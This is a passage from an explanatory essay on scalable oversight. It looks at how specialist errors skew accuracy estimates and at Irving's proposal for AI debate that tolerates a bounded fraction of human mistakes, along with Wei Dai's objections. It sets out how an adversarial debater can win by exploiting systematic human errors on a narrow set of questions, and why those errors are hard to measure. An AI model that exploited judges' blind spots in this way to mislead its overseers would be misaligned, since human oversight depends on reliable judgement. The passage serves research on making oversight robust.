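The experiments show that the statistics work, but not that specialists are reliable, since no specialists took part. Suppose specialists fail to recognize 20% of the cases in their own field. If the system's errors are unrelated to theirs, a system that chooses among four options and is right 70% of the time would appear to be right only about 59% of the time, because the method penalizes it for correctly identifying cases that the specialists miss. If the system is always wrong on those cases too, its estimated accuracy is 72%, which is slightly too high. Yin and colleagues leave biased and uncertain experts to future work, and point to existing methods for noisy complementary labels. These methods would again require some knowledge of how often the specialists are wrong.

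Complementary labels also don't help when the only options are right and wrong, because excluding one is the same as choosing the other. Developers would have to divide the task by expertise, for example by asking each engineer whether a bug is in the part of the program they maintain.

### Debate that tolerates some human errors

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and people judge only the small questions that the argument depends on. This could reduce a task that is too hard for people to questions they can answer. But systematic errors on those questions can still decide the debate.

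In a May 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Geoffrey Irving proposed a version of debate that tolerates such errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of replacements.

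Suppose ε is 1%. If Alice's case depends on one narrow kind of question that makes up less than 1% of the total, Bob can overturn all the answers to those questions and win. If she has several independent arguments that use different kinds of question, Bob may not be able to block them all. Alice therefore has to avoid relying on any small group of judgements, including those that people get wrong.

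Bob's set is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Developers can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular question, and reset him after each reply so that he stays consistent. They can also test him on random questions, and if he rejects none of 300, they can be about 95% confident that he rejects fewer than 1% overall. But Cliff has to anticipate much of the debate, which could be very hard, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

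A more basic difficulty is deciding which questions the error rate should cover. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If half of the debaters' questions come from that 1%, people will be wrong on half of the questions in the debate. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make the debate safe. Developers could instead use the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these correctly.

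Wei Dai objected that developers cannot verify ε by experiment, because for many of the relevant questions there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. Dai also doubted that Alice could win many debates. Suppose the dispute is whether a certain program ever stops, and the judge can answer such questions about any program. Questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overturn every useful answer. Alice would then have to prove her claim without the judge. A debate about a highly specialized research problem might fail the same way.

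Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. Developers could have a team of experts spend longer on a sample of questions and compare the team's answers with the usual ones. This would give them some information about ε if they knew which distribution of questions to sample. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the AI system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

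Comparison with a better-resourced team is the more informative of the two methods, but it measures only the errors the team corrects. If ordinary judges are wrong on 7% of questions and the team makes the same mistake on 3% of all questions, the comparison will give an ε of 4%. Choosing ε by usefulness doesn't measure human error. A system might stop making progress once ε exceeds 2%, even though people are wrong on 10% of its questions.

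Irving's protocol allows experts to get some hard questions wrong, and developers don't need to know which ones, but the total error must be small. In the approval example, judges make errors on 5% of the easiest answers and 32% of those at d = 0.9. If these errors are systematic, ε would have to be about 0.05 for debates that end in easy questions and 0.32 for those that end in hard ones. Alice would probably have few arguments that could survive if Bob could overturn a third of all human answers.
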